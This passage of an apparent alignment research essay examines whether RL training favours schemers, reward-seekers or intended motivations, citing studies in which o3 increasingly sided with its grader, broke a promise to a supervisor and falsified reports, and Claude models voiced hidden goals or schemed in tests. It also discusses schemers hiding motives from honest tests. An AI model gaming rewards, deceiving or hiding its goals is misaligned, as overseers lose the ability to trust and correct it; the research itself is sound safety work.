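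The same reader objected that the model attaches no penalty to learning a skill. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the specific skill for each task, training might develop that skill and leave out the reasoning about reward. The post's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does not improve performance with reward-seeking. The author proposes testing the model by building language models in which researchers can control each quantity.

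Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, attributes changes in how common a trait is to separate training pressures. They tested it on several reinforcement learning setups and models. They want quantitative measurements to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The claim in *Physics of RL* that variety favours reward-seeking is one such argument. Even if that claim is right, variety would not necessarily favour either of two equally general motivations that score the same on every task.

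### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a large training run. It studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what each version believed about the grader.

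They did this by fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy of a model learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If each copy used the style it had learned the grader preferred more often than the other copy did, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers repeated this with three features of coding style, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation.

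Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

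The change was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time with documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent with documents in which it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

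The researchers also checked the method on models with known motivations. They could usually tell which authority a model had been trained to please, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested a version of another OpenAI model that others had trained to exploit flaws in grading. It was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original model, with an average gap on one feature of 86 percentage points, up from 33.

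These results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, but they don't show why. Thinking about the grader may have earned more reward on some tasks, as *Physics of RL* would explain it. Or it may have earned the same reward as other approaches and grown because the model was already doing it often. The study covers only one run, so it can't show whether a different start or a different sequence of early successes would have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for itself or as a means to something else, so some of the increase could be scheming.

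A direct test would give two behaviours the same reward and vary only how common they are at the start. Geodesic proposes fine-tuning models to show a harmless trait at different rates, such as calling bugs in code "goblins", then checking how common the trait is after reinforcement learning. Barzdukas and colleagues' method could make this test cleaner by using two named policies that both answer every training question and start at 60 and 40 per cent. If the odds stayed at 3 to 2 on both easy and hard questions, the starting model would be acting like a fixed prior. If the lead grew, and by more on harder questions, the training data would be shifting the odds between behaviours that earn the same reward.

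## How predictions about motivations change when the prior is not fixed

Until someone runs this kind of test on a large model, we won't know how closely its training resembles a draw from a fixed prior. We can still work out how much the predictions depend on that resemblance. The table applies the counting and simplicity arguments under four assumptions about training. In every row, schemers, reward-seekers and models with the intended motivation would all earn the same reward.

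| What decides the outcome | Strict counting | Hazy counting | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed prior that is not a norm | Fails unless the prior gives equal weight to whatever one counts | Stands until someone measures the prior | Stands if short goals gain more than the schemer's extra reasoning costs |
| A bias that varies with the data | Fails, because no single set of equally likely models applies to every dataset | Stands, though evidence from one dataset may not apply to another | Fails as a general rule, because the odds on one dataset may not hold on the next |
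| Chance early in training | Fails, unless one counts only goals that training can reach from the early model | Stands, because many early goals could lead to scheming | Fails where it compares finished models, though simplicity may affect what networks learn first |
| The pretrained model | Fails, because training starts much closer to some motivations than to others | Weakens as people learn more about the starting model | Fails if later training mostly adapts motivations the model already has |

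### Which motivations to expect

A prior based on description length or rank, neither of which is a norm, would still give two motivations the same odds on every training set that both fit. The odds depend on the measure. Description length favours schemers if the intended goal is complicated. Circuit size might favour reward-seekers, which pursue the score directly instead of working out how it serves a long-term goal. Reward may also be a simple goal. Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting text is about as simple as any long-term goal, and Carlsmith doesn't see why reward in the current episode would be much more complicated. With any of these measures, developers could not change the odds by adding examples that all the candidates already handle correctly.

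If the bias varies with the training data, the ranking of the three motivations could change whenever developers changed the tasks, even if every run on the same tasks gave the same result. Tasks that constantly refer to what users want might favour the intended motivation, while very long tasks might favour models that plan far ahead, including schemers. These are guesses, since nobody has measured such an effect.

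If chance early in training decides which motivations a model ends up with, we should expect a mixture of motivations across runs. In the toy models of reinforcement learning, an approach that happened to succeed first could keep its lead. Hubinger and Carlsmith both expect early goals to be rough versions of what training rewards, so many runs might end with a slightly wrong version of the intended motivation. A run would produce a schemer if an early goal became long-term and then lasted, or a reward-seeker if the model began thinking about its grader before other habits became established.

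If the pretrained model determines which motivations emerge from training, the most likely ones are those it learned from text. Helpful assistants and treacherous computers both appear often in text. Characters who care only about a grader's score are probably rarer, so reward-seeking would depend more on reinforcement learning. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting some ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. But reward-seeking increased during o3's training, so the starting model did not fully determine its motivations.

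The hazy argument holds up best because it is a claim about our ignorance. *Summing up Scheming AIs*, Section 5 of Carlsmith's report, expresses the worry that almost all the models training might have selected would be earning high reward in order to gain power. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model*, Carlsmith mentions Mark Xu's related argument that a capable model pursues many things as means to other ends, so most models that pursue any given objective probably do so as a means. This argument also counts models, and it also depends on how likely training is to reach each one. Carlsmith admits that he may take scheming seriously mainly because the people around him do.

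### The hydrogen example

The assumptions also lead to different predictions about what a schemer would want. In Carlsmith's hydrogen example, strong selection for simplicity leads to schemers with the simplest long-term goal, such as maximising hydrogen, whatever the training tasks were.

With a fixed prior, this follows from the constant-odds property. Suppose the hydrogen goal takes 30 bits and "collect gold things for ever" takes 40 (invented figures). A capable schemer with either goal would do well in training, so the hydrogen goal is about a thousand times as likely whether the tasks involve gold coins, chess or legal advice. If there were a billion equally simple long-term goals, as in Hubinger's calculation for a whole class, no particular goal would be likely, but the schemer's goal would still have no connection to its training.

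Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path of training. He points to human goals, which have an obvious relation to reproduction, although he notes that evolution is plausibly path-dependent too. He also questions why training would favour simple goals. A preference for simplicity helps a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple, but there is no true goal for it to help find unless there are moral facts to discover.

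The prediction changes if training makes some concepts easier to point at. Carlsmith suggests that people find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen" because threats mattered more to our ancestors. If practice with gold coins took 13 bits off the gold goal, it would become eight times as likely as the hydrogen goal. A prior over complete networks could still be fixed, because the data would only eliminate networks whose picture of the world didn't fit the data. But we could no longer rank goals by simplicity without looking at the training tasks.

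If the outcome depends on early accidents in training, a schemer's goal should grow out of something that helped in training, such as gold or curiosity. If it depends on the pretrained model, the goal should come from text. The little evidence available fits these two predictions better than the hydrogen one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a test in which they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged this goal. Claude 3 Opus has also occasionally schemed in tests to protect animal welfare or its own harmlessness.

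This evidence is weak because the paperclip answer followed a leading prompt, and because nobody knows whether either model was selected for simplicity as strongly as Carlsmith's example requires.

### Why Hubinger's two arguments are separate

Since Hubinger expects schemers whether path dependence is high or low, it might seem that no finding about path dependence could affect the prediction. But the arguments for the two cases have different premises:

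| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What Hubinger compares | The steps that lead to each kind of model | The finished models |
| Main premises | The model understands training before its goals are right, making those goals long-term is an easy way to raise the score, and the goals then last | Training favours short descriptions, schemers have the shortest goals, and the bias towards speed is weak |
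| What would undermine the argument | Late changes that erase early goals | A bias that does not follow description length |

Both arguments also assume that the intended goal is complicated and that a model must fully understand it to do well. Evidence against one of these shared premises would weaken both arguments. Evidence against a simplicity prior, by contrast, would not weaken the argument from high path dependence.

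The two arguments also don't reinforce each other, because a given training process cannot have both high and low path dependence. Suppose someone considers the two cases equally likely and puts the chance of a schemer at 60 per cent in each, so the overall chance is also 60 per cent. If new evidence reduces the chance of a schemer under low path dependence to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 40 per cent.

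The two cases are not exhaustive, as Hubinger told the audience. For example, every run on the same data might reach the same solution, but that solution might depend on the data in a way that no fixed prior describes, as with the single ReLU neuron. The first argument would then fail because early accidents would not matter, and comparing description lengths would not give reliable odds either.

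Combining parts of the two arguments also causes problems. Carlsmith points out that if training keeps simplifying a model's goals, a model with a complicated long-term goal cannot protect that goal by gaming training, so it may have no reason to try. By Carlsmith's account, Hubinger answered that the model might be the one training favours, so it should perform well in case it is. Carlsmith replies that a model that could tell its goal was not the simplest would know that training did not favour it.

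### Selection by behaviour

Suppose a buyer is looking very hard for the cheapest house but also has other preferences that nobody understands well. Carlsmith would predict the purchase mainly from the price, and he thinks similar reasoning may apply to predicting the model that training selects. The behavioral selection model develops this idea. It starts with how well each motivation does in training, then adds other influences.

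Mallen and Shlegeris treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward. To predict which patterns will last, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects. For example, a coding model's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how another network rates the result. These scores determine the reward, which determines how much influence the patterns behind those actions will have when people use the finished model. They then ask whether pursuing a given motivation's aim would increase that influence.

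Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that directly causes selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that selection would help them achieve, such as long-term power.
- "Kludges" combine narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the rating network in another.

A kludge may do badly on an unfamiliar task, where a more general motivation could find the best action straight away. But a kludge could be enough if developers use only a few types of reward. The intended motivation usually scores a little lower than these three, because graders sometimes reward things developers don't want.

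Several motivations earn the highest reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris add an "implicit prior", which covers everything besides reward that makes some motivations more likely than others. It includes simplicity, the number of goals that lead to scheming, the extra reasoning that some motivations require, and the influence of pretraining. They compare the prediction to a Bayesian update, in which a motivation that earns slightly less reward can remain likely if its prior probability was high enough.

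Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of pretraining on a model's motivations to fade as selection continues. For example, suppose a model starts out 90 times as likely to act on the intended motivation as to seek reward, but each training step improves the odds of reward-seeking by 1 per cent. The two become equally likely after about 450 steps. Other parts of the prior may not fade, such as the tendency of schemers to lose abilities that training never exercises.

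The behavioral selection model therefore does not need a fixed prior, but it does need one diagram to describe selection throughout training, which strong path dependence would prevent. For example, a model might try to cheat early in training, get caught a few times and never try again, even though subtler cheating would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible and say their approach would be of little help if it occurs.

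In a later clarification, Mallen stressed that the model also leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AI systems want. Culture shapes much of what people want, and AI systems that share memories or keep learning after release could change in a similar way. If so, even a complete theory of training bias would not be enough to predict their later motivations.

### Kinds of fitness-seeker

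Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is one of several similar motivations. A model might want high reward for the whole episode, or it might care only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually discounted. Or it might want influence after release, even if that means giving up reward now. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, the first two motivations produce the same behaviour, so training gives no reason to expect one over the other.

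Treating reward-seeking as a single goal in a counting argument therefore undercounts the alternatives to scheming. Correcting this changes the count only slightly, because each of these motivations is still fairly specific, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal.

### A prior learned from text

The persona selection model is a more specific account of what pretraining contributes. Marks and colleagues argue that a model has to simulate many people and characters to predict text well. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would respond that way.

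This would explain a surprising result. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. To see why, suppose an honest Assistant starts out 99 times as likely as a malicious one. If the honest character would write insecure code unprompted in one answer in a thousand and the malicious one in half its answers, a single example makes malice about five times as likely as honesty. If the user asked for insecure code and both characters would comply, the odds remain 99 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

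In its strictest form, this view treats later training as conditioning on evidence, with the pretrained model providing a fixed prior over characters. If an honest Assistant and a schemer would answer every training question identically, training would leave their relative odds unchanged. Those odds would depend on how plausible each character was after pretraining, not on how many goals could motivate scheming.

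The prior is fixed only during later training, and developers can change it by changing the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI behaviour to pretraining data. The resulting assistant behaved better when the descriptions were of good behaviour and worse when they were of bad behaviour. Text about existing AI systems also becomes training data for later ones, so the prior can change from one generation to the next.

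Marks and colleagues think the strict view, that later training only selects a character, is probably too strong. In one test, a user was about to flip a coin to choose between asking for help with a probability problem and asking for help poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue the user's message, it wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88 per cent of the time and the result that led to the poisoning request 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model typically assigned the two results about equal probability. Learning what the Assistant is like should not change a prediction about a fair coin, so later training had done more than select a character.

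Marks and colleagues' main claim is weaker. They argue that training tends to reuse existing characters because this is simpler than building new goals from nothing. This simplicity bias doesn't require a fixed prior, because what counts as simple depends on what the model has already learned. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any text, as when a network with random starting weights learns to play chess. They expect that much longer training after pretraining could make this more likely in language models. They did not find their account less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training, but they are unsure whether it will remain useful.

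### Checks, interventions and repeated runs

If early structure lasts, developers can learn a lot by inspecting a model midway through training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives the example of a model that answers questions honestly while it is still simple enough for researchers to verify this. The model would probably stay honest as it became more capable if path dependence were high, but if it were low, a late reorganisation could make the earlier check worthless.

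Hubinger sees another advantage in inspecting models early, because a model with only rough goals is not yet trying to hide them. Once the model is a schemer, penalising the deception researchers detect might only make it more cautious. Hubinger expects this problem whether path dependence is high or low.

The best time to intervene also depends on what shapes the bias. Correcting early goals makes sense if they last, although the correction might be too shallow to survive later training. If the pretrained model matters most, developers should change the pretraining text or choose a different starting model. If the bias varies with the data, extra examples that the model already handles correctly could still help, whereas they would not under a fixed prior.

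Checks on a model's motivations can also change which motivations training favors. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model full control over its reward in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept it. A schemer and a model that wants influence after release should both refuse, to hide their motivations. If developers keep training against failures on such tests, they may replace reward-seekers with models that are harder to detect. Redwood Research warns that competition could leave a company choosing between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs, and losing to its rivals.

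Variation between runs changes the risk across laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each train one model, and each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a schemer. The chance of at least one schemer is about 41 per cent, and the chance that all five are schemers is one in 100,000. If every run instead gives the same result, with a 10 per cent chance that it is a schemer, both chances are 10 per cent. Variation would also let a laboratory train several models and keep a good one, but only if its tests could identify schemers.

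If training is highly path-dependent, one laboratory cannot rely on another's safe result unless it closely copies the training procedure. Hebbar and Hubinger note that copying errors would be easier to notice if they also damaged the model's capabilities, but they think alignment is probably more sensitive to these errors than capabilities are.

If the pretrained model determines the outcome, results should carry over best between models that start from the same one. In AI 2027's scenario, developers rarely train from scratch and mostly continue training old models, so a motivation could pass from one version to the next. Carlsmith expects models trained in similar ways at different laboratories to have values closer to each other's than to a typical human's, though differences in training could make them diverge. Similar values would make one laboratory's findings more useful to another.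 They could also make scheming easier, because a schemer would have less need to protect its own goals if it expected later models to share them.
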